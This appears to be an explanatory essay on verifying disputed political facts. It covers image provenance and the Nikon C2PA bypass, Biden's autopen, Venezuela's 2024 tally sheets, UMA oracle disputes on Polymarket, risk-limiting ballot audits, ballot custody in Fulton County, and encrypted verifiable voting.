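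SynthID covers only material from Google's tools, so a picture without the watermark could come from another company's generator. Finding the watermark doesn't show whether the event took place, because someone may have used Google's software to alter a real photograph, perhaps only to sharpen it.

### Signed photographs and the Nikon failure

The other approach is to prove where a genuine picture came from. C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches a signed history to a file. A camera that supports it holds a private key and uses it to sign each image when it is taken, along with details such as the date. Editing software can add further signed entries. A viewer can check the signatures and trace the certificates back to a trusted company.

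Most pictures have no such history, and many websites remove it from uploaded files, so an enforcer can't treat an unsigned picture as fake. A signed picture can also mislead. If someone points a C2PA camera at a screen showing a deepfake, the resulting photograph will have a valid signature because the camera did take it.

In 2025 Nikon's version failed in a more basic way. The company added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way round it using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. He loaded an image file from elsewhere onto the memory card, chose it as the first exposure and took a nearly black second one. The camera signed the result, which looked like the first image, as its own photograph. The method also worked with an AI-generated picture. Nikon suspended the service in September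 and revoked the certificates it had issued.

The camera signed whatever its software passed to it, and one menu option let in material that had never come through the lens, so nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography. Revoking the certificates stopped further abuse but also left every genuine photograph signed with them without a valid certificate. A trusted timestamp showing that a photograph predated Horshack's discovery would not fully restore confidence in it, because someone else might have found the flaw earlier. An enforcer that had accepted an amendment based on such a photograph would then have needed a rule for reopening its decision.

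### President Biden's autopen

The dispute over President Biden's autopen is about whether he authorized the signatures, not whether they were forged. An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink, and Biden's staff used one on many documents, including pardons in his last weeks in office. In March 2025 Trump, his successor, declared some of these pardons void, alleging that Biden had not known about them. Biden told *The New York Times* in July that he had made every decision himself. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee argued that actions without proof of Biden's personal approval were invalid, and in November Trump declared everything Biden had signed by autopen cancelled.

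In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may sign a bill by telling a subordinate to affix the signature, for instance by autopen, as long as the president makes the decision. Examining the ink therefore cannot show whether the president made that decision. A digital signature would not help, because an aide with access to the key could use it in the same way as the autopen.

A note made at the time, recording what the president decided and who was present, would be better evidence. But a missing note does not prove that he decided nothing. If an enforcer cancelled every act with incomplete paperwork, each new president could search a predecessor's files for acts to undo. A short deadline for challenges would limit this.

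The person whose name is on the document is an obvious witness. Zelaya denied signing his letter, while Biden stands by his pardons. An enforcer that gave these statements great weight would have rejected the letter and accepted the pardons, probably correctly in both cases. But it should not treat such statements as conclusive, since a president who regretted a real resignation could also call it a forgery.

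### Asking a known channel

The African president checked the video of Macron's supposed loss of power by messaging Macron to ask. This is a better method than searching a video for flaws, as people did when they counted Netanyahu's fingers. Banks do much the same when they check an unusual payment request by calling the customer on the number they already have, ignoring any number in the message. This works however good the forgery is, because the forger would also have to control the reply.

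The enforcer would have to register its contacts before any dispute and start the exchange itself. In 2009 a familiar voice on the telephone was good evidence, but AI can now clone voices, so the contact should reply by signing a new number that the enforcer has sent. The enforcer must not treat silence as agreement, because Honduras lost electricity on the morning of the coup, and anyone staging another could cut the lines.

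A known official account can also post fabricated material. Trump released the official photograph of Maduro on his Truth Social account. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Post AI-Generated Video of Troops Kneeling and Praying* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the same account posted an AI-generated video of soldiers praying in front of planes, which fact-checkers had debunked in April. The enforcer should therefore ask for a specific statement, such as the text of the amendment and the names of those who voted for it, rather than rely on whatever an official account posts.

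It also matters whom the enforcer asks. If it had called Congress in Tegucigalpa on 28 June 2009, Saavedra would presumably have confirmed the letter, so it would have needed to call Zelaya. For the repeal of a term limit, it should contact the members listed as voting in favour and the leaders of the parties that opposed the change, as well as the speaker who sent the certificate.

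## Venezuela's 2024 tally sheets: proof of a vote that the authorities denied

In 2024, Venezuela's authorities denied a result that their own voting machines had printed, whereas people in power in Honduras had relied on a false document. The National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won the 28 July election. The opposition then published copies of more than 24,000 machine printouts, in which its candidate, Edmundo González, had over twice as many votes as Maduro.

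### What each machine printed

Venezuelans vote on touchscreen machines. The council had invited the Carter Center, a US non-profit, to observe the election, and the Center's report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, explains how the machines worked. A voter's fingerprint unlocked the machine, which stored the vote and printed a paper slip for the voter to check and put in a box. After the polls closed, each machine produced its results in four steps.

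1. Poll workers and the parties' witnesses signed with a finger on the touchscreen.
2. The machine printed a tally sheet, or *acta*, on security paper, with each candidate's votes and images of the signatures. At the top was a hash of the machine's vote record. At the bottom were a digital signature and a QR code that held the same results in a form a phone could read.
3. The machine sent its results to a national counting centre over an encrypted connection.
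4. It printed more copies of the sheet for the poll workers and witnesses. (Some stations did this before sending the results.)

At just over half of the machines, the rules then required a public count of the paper slips.

A party can use the copies to run a parallel count, adding up its witnesses' sheets and comparing the total with the official one. Officials who change a number in the central computer cannot also change the paper copies that thousands of witnesses have already taken home.

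Tens of thousands of opposition witnesses and volunteers photographed the sheets with their own phones. Soldiers, police and ruling-party loyalists kept some witnesses out of polling stations, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, 2024). Even so, by 2 August the opposition had published 24,532 of the 30,026 sheets, or 81.7 per cent.

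### National totals and nothing else

Shortly after midnight on election night, the council announced that Maduro had 51.2 per cent and González 44.2, with 80 per cent of results in. On 2 August it gave Maduro 6.4 million votes and González 5.3 million, with 96.87 per cent in. It published neither its own tally sheets nor any results by polling station, and blamed a cyberattack.

The Carter Center found this explanation weak. The council itself said that the network that carried the results had no connection to the internet. It later said the attack had hit its website, but the council could still have given the parties the data on a flash drive. It also cancelled three audits, one of which would have compared a sample of machines with their sheets, their paper slips and the central count.

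The first announcement also had an oddity similar to Russia's round percentages. The council reported 5,150,092 votes for Maduro, 4,445,978 for González and 462,704 for everyone else, a total of 10,058,774. Taking exactly 51.2, 44.2 and 4.6 per cent of that total and rounding to the nearest vote gives all three numbers. A tenth of a percentage point was about 10,000 votes, so the chance of a real count matching this way is about one in 10,000 for one candidate and one in 100 million for two. A press officer may have had only the total and the rounded percentages and worked backwards, but the announced figures would still not be the counted ones.

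Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal of Justice to verify the result, and on 22 August it ruled that he had won. The court published no method, excluded the opposition's witnesses and worked from material the council had supplied in secret, so its ruling did not independently confirm the result.

### Three checks of the arithmetic

AP extracted the results from the QR codes in the opposition's images of the tally sheets. It could read 96 per cent of them, which covered about 79 per cent of all voting machines and 10.26 million votes. González had 6.89 million of these votes and Maduro had 3.13 million.

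If the machines with missing sheets recorded as many votes on average as the others, the national total was about 12.99 million (10.26 million ÷ 0.79), and the missing sheets held about 2.7 million votes. González led by 3.76 million votes in the available sheets, so he would still have won by about a million if every missing vote had gone to Maduro.

The missing sheets were not a random sample, though, and their machines could have recorded more votes than average. Two other checks do not assume that these machines were typical. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the election-monitoring group MOE Colombia, started with the council's own national total and subtracted the votes it had read. The Carter Center assumed that every registered voter at the missing stations had turned out and chosen Maduro.

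| Check | Share of sheets | González | Maduro | Lead | Most votes still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Cano and colleagues | 79% | 6.89m | 3.13m | 3.76m | 2.73m |
| MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 6.39m | 2.89m | 3.50m | 2.82m |
| Carter Center | 81.7% | 7.16m | 3.24m | 3.92m | 3.58m |

The Colombian calculation has a small gap because the council's total left out about 3 per cent of tally sheets. Allowing for them raises the missing votes to about 3.2 million, which is still too few. In the Carter Center's extreme scenario, González wins by about 338,000 votes, more than the roughly 69,000 people who had registered to vote abroad.

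The Carter Center also compared a random sample of 100 sheets with the opposition's transcriptions and found no discrepancies. If more than 3 per cent of the transcriptions had been wrong, the sample would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of including an error.

The missing sheets could not explain the difference between the two sides' figures. MOE Colombia counted 6.39 million votes for González on 73 per cent of the sheets, while the council credited him with 5.33 million on 97 per cent. A candidate's total cannot fall as more results come in, so either the council's figures were false or a great many of the sheets were.

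### What would have to be true for the sheets to be fake

All three checks used images from the opposition's website, so a successful forgery would have made all three wrong. AP said it could not independently verify the sheets' authenticity.

Forging them would have been very hard. Caracas Chronicles' *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard. Here’s Why* considers whether the government could have faked its own set, but most of the obstacles would apply to the opposition too. Printing new sheets from the real machines required a key that the council and the parties held in separate parts. The alternative was to counterfeit the sheets, and for that to have happened, all of the following would have to be true:

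- Within days of the vote, the forgers produced more than 24,000 sheets with matching results, QR codes, hashes and signatures.
- They also imitated the uneven quality of photographs from thousands of different phones.
- They faked, or correctly predicted, the sheets that people filmed and posted on election night. A Venezuelan fact-checking group compared these with the opposition's set and found them consistent.
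- The poll workers whose names appeared on false sheets did not expose them.
- The ruling party, which had its own witnesses and was entitled to its own copies, chose not to publish the genuine sheets.

The last condition is the hardest to believe, because a few hundred conflicting sheets would have badly damaged the opposition's case, yet neither the council nor the ruling party produced any. The Carter Center examined original paper copies, found all the required security features and concluded, probably correctly, that the sheets were authentic.

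Maduro and his campaign manager, Jorge Rodríguez, replied that the sheets lacked signatures from the council's representative, poll workers and witnesses. This objection is weak because government supporters had kept some of those witnesses out. If an enforcer rejected every sheet without a full set of signatures, a government could cancel any station's result by locking out one person. MOE Colombia examined social media claims that signatures were repeated and, in at least 100 images, found one case where signatures looked similar, next to different identity numbers.

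The cryptography could have settled the matter sooner if the council had published the machines' public keys before the election. Anyone could then have tested the digital signature on a legible sheet without the council's help. The printed hash was useful only to someone who could compare it with the vote record, which was inside machines in military custody.

The sheets are strong evidence that the record was genuine and accurate, but they cannot show that people voted freely. The council had kept the opposition's preferred candidate, María Corina Machado, off the ballot, and most Venezuelans abroad could not register. Those restrictions favoured Maduro, so they do not weaken the case that he lost.

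A parliament could use the same method for amendments by giving each member and party a signed list of the votes before the speaker's office announces the total. The enforcer could then compare copies from both sides.

### How UMA's optimistic oracle works

A group of cryptocurrency holders also had to judge the Venezuelan evidence, because people had bet on the election. On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, users buy shares that pay US$1 if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents implies a chance of roughly 75 per cent. The smart contract that pays the winners needs an oracle to supply the result.

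*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) surveys the designs. The simplest is a named arbiter. The Associated Press has experimented with writing US election results to the Ethereum blockchain, and some developers are testing AI models as arbiters. Another design takes the median of several reports. If five reporters give a price as 100, 101, 101, 102 and 900, the median is 101 and the outlier has no effect. But the median offers little protection if all five use the same manipulated source. A contract could also settle without an oracle once a share has traded above 99 cents for long enough, but a cheat could hold the price there by trading with themselves.

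Polymarket uses an "optimistic" oracle called UMA, which accepts a claim unless someone challenges it. UMA's documentation describes the process.

1. A proposer states the answer, such as "Maduro won: no", and puts up a bond, which is money they will lose if the claim is wrong.
2. Others then have a challenge window, typically two hours. If nobody objects, the oracle treats the claim as true. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) estimates that only about 1.5 per cent of claims draw a challenge.
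3. A challenger has to put up a bond too, and the dispute then goes to people who hold UMA's own cryptocurrency token. They have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes and another 24 to reveal them. Votes count in proportion to the tokens each holder has staked.
4. The losing side pays. If both bonds were US$10,000, the winner gets back US$15,000 and the protocol keeps US$5,000. Token holders who voted with the majority earn a reward, and those who did not lose some of their stake.

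The protocol keeps half of the losing bond because a dishonest proposer who saw a challenge coming could otherwise challenge their own claim first and recover everything.

*Guessing Is Not Judging*, by Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmueller, argues that the voting rewards pay voters for predicting the majority, which gives them little reason to judge the evidence for themselves. If the truth is obvious, voters expect each other to vote for it, and the system works. But if most voters seem to share a mistake, a voter earns money by voting for the mistake too. The incentive is therefore least reliable in the cases that usually reach a vote, because obvious cases seldom do.

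### The decision for González

Polymarket's rules for the Venezuelan market made "official information from Venezuela" the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" would "also suffice". The rules did not cover a disagreement between the two.

The price of a bet on Maduro rose to about 95 cents after the council's announcement, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous account of the dispute. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) records that the price had fallen to 75 cents by 2 August and 57 cents by 5 August. UMA's voters then resolved the market, which had US$6.15 million in bets, in favour of González.

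The argument for their decision is that the market was about who won, and the sheets showed that González had. The rules allowed credible reporting as a source, and CriptoNoticias reports that Polymarket relied on that clause. The council had also failed to publish the detailed results that would normally support an official announcement.

The opposing argument is that the word "primary" should have some effect. The council had named a winner, and a reader could take the second clause as a fallback for when there was no official answer. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* doubts that Maduro legitimately won but still argues that the wording favoured him. Metaculus, a forecasting site whose question allowed official results "or other credible sources", resolved it in Maduro's favour. Another site, Manifold, had avoided the problem by asking whom the council would declare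 the winner.

The voters were right about the election, but they may have misread the rules. People who bet on what the council would announce had a reasonable complaint. Rules like these should specify what evidence would disqualify an official source.

Polymarket's rules for the US presidential election that year were clearer. Fortune (2024) reports that three news organizations had to name the same winner, or the market would wait and pay out on whoever was inaugurated. The first part might have worked in Venezuela if drafters had chosen outlets beyond the government's control, but the fallback would have settled in Maduro's favor because he stayed in office.

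Better evidence cannot settle every dispute of this kind. In January 2026 Polymarket chose "No" as the outcome of a US$10.5 million market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, even though US forces had captured Maduro (DeFi Rate, *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*, 2026). In June another market stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran was the "permanent" end to hostilities that the contract required (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026).

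### A quarter of the votes in one person's hands

In March 2025 a Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. Neither side had signed anything, but UMA's voters settled the US$7 million market as "yes". ForkLog (2025), citing a journalist, reports that one large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25 per cent of the vote. Cryptonewz (2025) instead identifies a single account with about 1.3 million tokens, so the size of the bloc is uncertain.

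Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that called for refunds, according to a second Cryptonewz report. UMA's supporters rejected the word "attack". *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* gives their view some support, since it found no sign that anyone had made much money from the wrong result.

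A bloc with a quarter of the votes needs much less support from everyone else to get its answer accepted. If a bloc holds a share *b* and an answer needs a share *t*, the bloc must win (*t* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) of the other votes. With a bloc of 25 per cent and a simple majority rule, that is one third.

In May 2025 UMA raised the threshold to 65 per cent, so the same bloc would need 53 per cent of the other votes. If no answer reaches the threshold, the vote goes to another round. The change makes a false answer harder to pass, but it also lets a group with just over 35 per cent of the votes block any answer, including a true one. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest wallets had 45.6 per cent of the votes, enough to block any result, and that the 13 largest had more than 65 per cent, enough to decide one. Even fewer people may be involved, since one person can own several wallets.

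Voting power has remained concentrated. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* summarizes a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets controlled half of the voting power. In April 2026, about 230 disputed contracts with more than US$1 billion in trading volume went to a vote. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found at least one voter had money on the outcome in roughly one in five disputes.

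### What if the prize were a country?

UMA is secure only if corrupting the vote costs more than the attacker could gain. UMA estimates the cost as the price of 51 per cent of its tokens, and the gain as the money held in contracts that use the oracle. As that money grows, the protocol can charge fees and buy tokens, which should raise their price and make an attack more expensive.

Definalist, an undated and anonymous analysis, counts 34.7 million tokens in the main voting contracts, worth US$86.8 million at US$2.50 each. As a rough estimate, if the holders of all those tokens voted honestly, an attacker who needed 65 per cent of the vote would have to add about 64.5 million tokens, at a cost of US$161 million. Buying that many would push the price up, but the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards and lose only the difference. If the price halved, that loss would be about US$81 million.

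An attacker might also not need to buy any tokens, because they could bribe or threaten the existing large holders. Rahman and colleagues point out that a successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

The condition fails when the answer is worth far more outside the oracle's contracts than inside them. The Venezuelan market held about US$6 million. If an enforcer had used the same vote to decide who would govern Venezuela, the winner would have gained control of the army, the courts and the oil revenue, and a claim to gold in London worth roughly US$4 billion, about 25 times the US$161 million in the example. A government could also pay for the attack with public money, and losing a stake would hardly deter a president who expected prison after leaving office.

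In principle, the tokens could be valuable enough to make such an attack unprofitable, but they would have to be worth more than everything a ruler could extract from the country. Whoever could afford most of them would then have the final say on its constitution. Tokens could more plausibly be valuable enough to protect a small club's charter, where an attacker has less to gain and a court can reverse a bad result.

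The tally sheets were protected differently, because tens of thousands of people held or had photographed them, many of those people wanted the government to lose, and nobody could buy control of the sheets on an exchange. UMA's voters reached the right answer when Venezuela's highest court did not, perhaps partly because Maduro could not easily arrest them and had little reason to bribe them. He would have had a strong reason to bribe them if their vote had decided whether he stayed in power. An enforcer could reasonably use a token vote to trigger an inquiry, but not to choose a president or confirm the repeal of a term limit.

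## Ballot audits and verifiable voting: checking a result without trusting the counters

The tally sheets that Venezuela's opposition published showed what the voting machines had counted. Checking whether the machines had counted correctly would have required comparing the sheets with the paper slips in the ballot boxes. Colorado makes this kind of comparison after every statewide election, using a random sample of ballots. It was the first US state to require such an audit, in a 2009 law, and held its first in November 2017, according to Colorado Public Radio (2022).

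Coloradans cast nearly 2.74 million ballots in November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). The post-election audit found no discrepancies caused by the voting system, and there have been none since 2017, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). Jena Griswold, the secretary of state who announced this, had won the race for attorney general in the same election. Anyone who distrusted her would want to check the audit themselves.

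### The risk limit

Colorado uses a risk-limiting audit. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, where "outcome" means who or what won, not the exact totals. With a limit of 5 per cent, if the machine count produced the wrong outcome, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it.

This is different from a 5 per cent chance that a certified result is wrong. If machines named the wrong winner in one election in 100, at most about one certified result in 2,000 would be wrong.

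An audit can also run longer than necessary, even to a full hand count, when the reported outcome is right. This takes extra time and money but doesn't cause a false rejection, because the hand count will confirm the outcome. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) notes that auditors can switch to a full hand count at any time without increasing the risk. An enforcer with doubts about an amendment could therefore safely request a full count.

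### Ballot polling for a 55–45 result

The simplest method is a ballot-polling audit, in which auditors draw ballots at random and read them without checking the machine's reading of each one. Suppose officials report that an amendment passed by 55 per cent to 45. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each yes ballot they draw and by 0.9 for each no ballot, and stop when the score reaches 20. The multipliers are the reported shares divided by the share in a tie (0.55 ÷ 0.50 and 0.45 ÷ 0.50), and 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 per cent.

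Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, explains why this works by comparing such a score to a gambler's fortune. If the vote was a tie, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with US$1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching US$20, however long the game lasts. If "no" actually won, the chance is even lower. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot without raising the risk above 5 per cent.

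If the report is right, the score tends to rise. Its logarithm rises by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, per ballot. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the audit takes about 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 ballots on average. For example, 330 yes ballots and 270 no ballots give a score of 20.2.

*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) approximates the average number of ballots an audit must draw as 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin. The formula doesn't depend on the number of voters, so with a 5 per cent risk limit and a 10 per cent margin, the average is about 600 ballots for a large city or a whole country. Because the number needed varies by chance, officials who want a 90 per cent chance of finishing in one round should draw two to four times the average.

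The fixed multipliers work badly when the winner is right but the reported share is too high. If yes really got 52 per cent, the score would tend to shrink, and the audit would probably end in a full hand count even though the amendment had passed. Stark's method avoids much of this counting by replacing the reported share with an estimate that the auditors update from the ballots already drawn.

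### Comparing each ballot with the machine's record

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots because the auditors also know how the machine read each one. Recording a no as a yes changes the margin by two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots to turn a tie into a reported 10-point win for yes. If 5 per cent were misread, the chance that a random sample of 59 ballots includes no misread ballots is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so a sample of 59 with no errors is enough. Real audits usually draw a few more to allow for harmless errors.

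| Reported margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Comparison, if the sample has no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 59 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 119 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 299 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 598 |

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires comparison audits in every county whose machines can export a record of each ballot. It caps the risk limit for statewide contests in these audits at 5 per cent.

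1. Each county compiles a manifest, independently of the voting system, that lists every batch of ballots, its size and the sealed container that holds it.
2. On the tenth day after the election, the county sends the state this manifest and the machines' record of every ballot, with a hash of each file.
3. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit number. A program uses the number to choose the ballots. In 2025 the number was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).
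4. Auditors from different parties fetch the chosen ballots, or watch staff do so, and check the seals against the custody log. They then report the markings on each ballot, and the state compares these with the machine's record. If there are too many errors, the state draws more ballots, up to a full hand count.

Counties have to submit their files before anyone rolls the die that selects which ballots to audit. Otherwise, a cheat who knew which ballots the auditors would inspect could falsify the records of all the others.

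The secretary of state still has a lot of influence over the audit, because the office chooses which contests to audit and can change the requirements by order. The November 2026 ballot included several constitutional amendments (Hense, 2026, *2026 Colorado General Election Results*). The risk limit applies only to the contests the secretary selects, so an enforcer would need to check that the amendment it is verifying was one of them.

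Other states audit whole batches, which takes much more work. Stark (2023) calculates that checking a presidential result in California would take about 70 ballots if they were compared one by one and about 26,700 if they were compared in batches. In November 2026 Georgia's auditors counted more than a million ballots by hand across 20 contests, and their count matched the reported votes 99.98 per cent of the time, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Georgia's larger sample is not necessarily stronger evidence than Colorado's, because most Georgia voters mark their choices on a touchscreen that prints the ballot.

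*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) cites experiments in which voters rarely checked the printouts from touchscreen voting machines and rarely noticed errors, even after being told to look. If a touchscreen prints the wrong choice and the voter misses it, the audit will confirm the wrong vote. When a voter does notice, officials can't tell whether the voter or the machine made the mistake.

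### Supermajorities and minimum turnout

Many amendments need a supermajority, so the audit has to show that yes passed the required share. This can be difficult even when yes is far ahead of no. Suppose an amendment needs two-thirds and officials report that 70 per cent voted yes. The multipliers become 0.70 ÷ 0.667 = 1.05 for a yes ballot and 0.30 ÷ 0.333 = 0.90 for a no ballot. The audit examines about 1,200 ballots on average, compared with about 36 if a simple majority were enough.

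Auditors can use the same test to check a reported defeat. If officials report a yes vote of 64 per cent, auditors can test whether it really fell short of two-thirds. An enforcer should require this as well, because a government that opposed a popular amendment could falsify the count to defeat it.

Some constitutions also require yes votes from a minimum share of the electorate. Denmark's requires at least 40 per cent of everyone entitled to vote. According to *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024), auditors can generally test any condition made by adding and subtracting multiples of vote totals. With 1 million eligible voters and 600,000 ballots cast, a 40 per cent rule requires 400,000 yes votes. That is two-thirds of the ballots, so the auditors could use the two-thirds test above.

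A minimum turnout is harder to audit, because a sample of ballots does not show whether ballots were added. In Russia in 2020, an honest sample that included the added yes ballots would have confirmed the inflated result. Auditors would have to compare the number of ballots with the number of people marked as having voted, and check that those people exist and are eligible. The size of the electorate also comes from an official register, so anyone who controls the register can remove names to make the minimum easier to reach.

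### Chain of custody and Fulton County's ballots

Colorado law defines an incorrect outcome as one that differs from what a full recount would produce, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*. A risk-limiting audit of this kind assumes the paper ballots are genuine. In the Russian town of Vlasikha, where someone swapped ballots overnight, it would have confirmed the false result at any risk limit. Officials therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the ballots were and who had access to them from the time people voted until the audit ended.

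The paper record also has to be complete. Stark's software applies a rule called "phantoms to evil zombies", which treats any ballot the auditors cannot find as evidence against the reported outcome. A few missing ballots make the audit longer, but if enough are missing to reverse the result, the audit cannot confirm it.

Even a lawful search can break the chain of custody, as a dispute in Georgia shows. On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a warrant took the records of the 2020 presidential election from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Groves (2026) reports in *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* that they took more than 650 boxes. Joe Biden narrowly won Georgia in 2020 and several counts confirmed his victory, but President Trump has never accepted it.

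Fulton County's *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) described the records taken in the FBI's search as the original and only copy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the county had already lost some of the scanned images of its 528,777 ballots, and that officials dismissed the loss as insignificant because the paper originals still existed. After the search, the FBI held those originals. Robb Pitts, who chairs the county commission, said he could no longer assure anyone that the ballots were secure (Georgia Public Broadcasting, 2026). An election analyst told The Current (2026) that the county had kept strict logs of everyone with access, but that the logs would now have a gap and a court would probably not admit the ballots as evidence.

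The county can no longer prove that nobody altered a ballot, although the gap does not show that anyone did. The earlier counts keep their value because officials made them while custody was intact. A new count of the same boxes would be weaker evidence, whichever candidate it favoured. An enforcer should record when custody broke and require strong independent evidence before letting a count made after that date overturn one made before it.

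A seizure before the audit would do much more damage, because it would leave no trustworthy paper to audit. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) warns that seizures during an election could disrupt the count. It also reports that a sheriff in Riverside County, California, who was running for governor, seized ballots there a few weeks after the Fulton search. In May a federal judge let the Justice Department keep Fulton's ballots (Brumback, 2026, *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia*). He stressed that he might have ruled differently if the FBI had intervened during an active election (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Judge denies Fulton County bid to retrieve 2020 ballots seized by FBI*).

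Seals and logs protect ballots from thieves, but they cannot stop an agency with a warrant from taking them. For an amendment vote, a drafter could bar anyone from moving the ballots until the audit is complete, and give each party the right to send observers with any box that leaves the building. If a government ignored these rules, it would at least leave a visible gap in the custody record.

Ten months after the search, prosecutors had brought no charges, but the dispute now included copies of the records. On 24 November a state judge ordered the county to give the State Election Board unredacted copies, and the county appealed. A judge then halted the handover hours before it was due, according to Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026). The county objected that the records could reveal how people voted. Groves reports that earlier in the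 year a Princeton researcher had used AI to exploit a weakness in Georgia's voting system that could expose some people's votes with high confidence.

Colorado's rule requires counties to redact any ballot record that someone could link to a voter. This protects the voter, but an enforcer that received only the redacted file could not add up the votes itself.

### A tally of encrypted votes

End-to-end verifiable voting systems are designed to avoid this conflict by publishing every ballot in encrypted form. Ben Adida released one such system, Helios, in 2008, and universities and associations have used it for online elections. ElectionGuard, free software that Microsoft launched in 2019, adds similar checks to voting machines in polling stations. These systems use three checks.

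First, the voter tests whether the device encrypted the right choice. The device displays a short code for the encrypted ballot, and the voter decides whether to cast that ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the device must reveal the random number it used, so the voter can repeat the encryption on another computer. The voter then discards the challenged ballot and fills in a new one. A dishonest device has to commit to its code before the voter decides whether to challenge the ballot.

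Second, the voter looks for the code of the cast ballot on a public list. Third, anyone can check that officials counted the whole list correctly, without decrypting any individual ballot.

The third check relies on a form of encryption that lets people add votes without reading them. In a toy version of the method Helios uses, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The secret key is 6, and the public key is 2⁶, which comes to 18. Each device picks a random number r and computes 2ʳ and 18ʳ. It doubles the second number if the vote is yes, then publishes both.

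| Voter | Vote | r | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| B | No | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Product of the column | | | 12 | 13 |

Voters A and B voted differently but have the same second number, so neither column reveals a vote by itself. To count, anyone can multiply together the numbers in each column, which gives 12 for the first and 13 for the second. Officials then raise 12 to the power of the secret key, 6, which gives 9, the combined effect of all the random numbers. The number that gives 13 when multiplied by 9 is 4, because 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Each yes vote doubled the product, and 4 is 2 × 2, so there were two yes votes.

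A cheating voter could double the second number five times and cast five votes. Each ballot therefore comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets anyone check that the ballot contains exactly one valid vote without learning which. Officials publish a similar proof that they used the correct key to get 9. Real systems use far larger numbers. They can also split the secret key among several officials so that no official can read individual ballots alone, but losing one part of the key can leave an election without a result.

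### Few checks, extra voters and infected devices

The first check works only if enough people do it. If each voter has a 1 per cent chance of challenging a ballot and malware changes 300 votes, the chance that nobody catches it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if changing 10 votes is enough to change the result, the malware would escape detection about 90 per cent of the time. Detection would be even less likely if the malware could predict who would not check, or if it also controlled the second computer. Trained volunteers could make many of the challenges, which would work well for machines in a polling station. It would help less when people vote at home, because testing a volunteer's laptop doesn't show whether anyone else's has malware.

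A complaint is also hard to judge, because a voter who reports that the device encrypted the wrong choice may have pressed the wrong button or may be lying to discredit the vote. An enforcer could treat a cluster of complaints as a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't cancel an amendment because of a few.

The proofs also do not show that every ballot came from an eligible person. A dishonest election server could cast ballots for people who did not vote. Officials can publish the names of everyone recorded as voting so that nonvoters can object, but this exposes them to pressure and works only if they check the list. Requiring a personal digital signature on each ballot is stronger, but the result then depends on the office that issues the signing keys.

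### The cost of resisting coercion

A voter at a polling station takes home a code that does not reveal the vote, so it cannot prove to anyone how they voted. When someone votes from home, a coercer can watch them do it. Estonia lets people vote online as often as they like and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can change it later. A coercer can defeat this by staying with the voter until the deadline.

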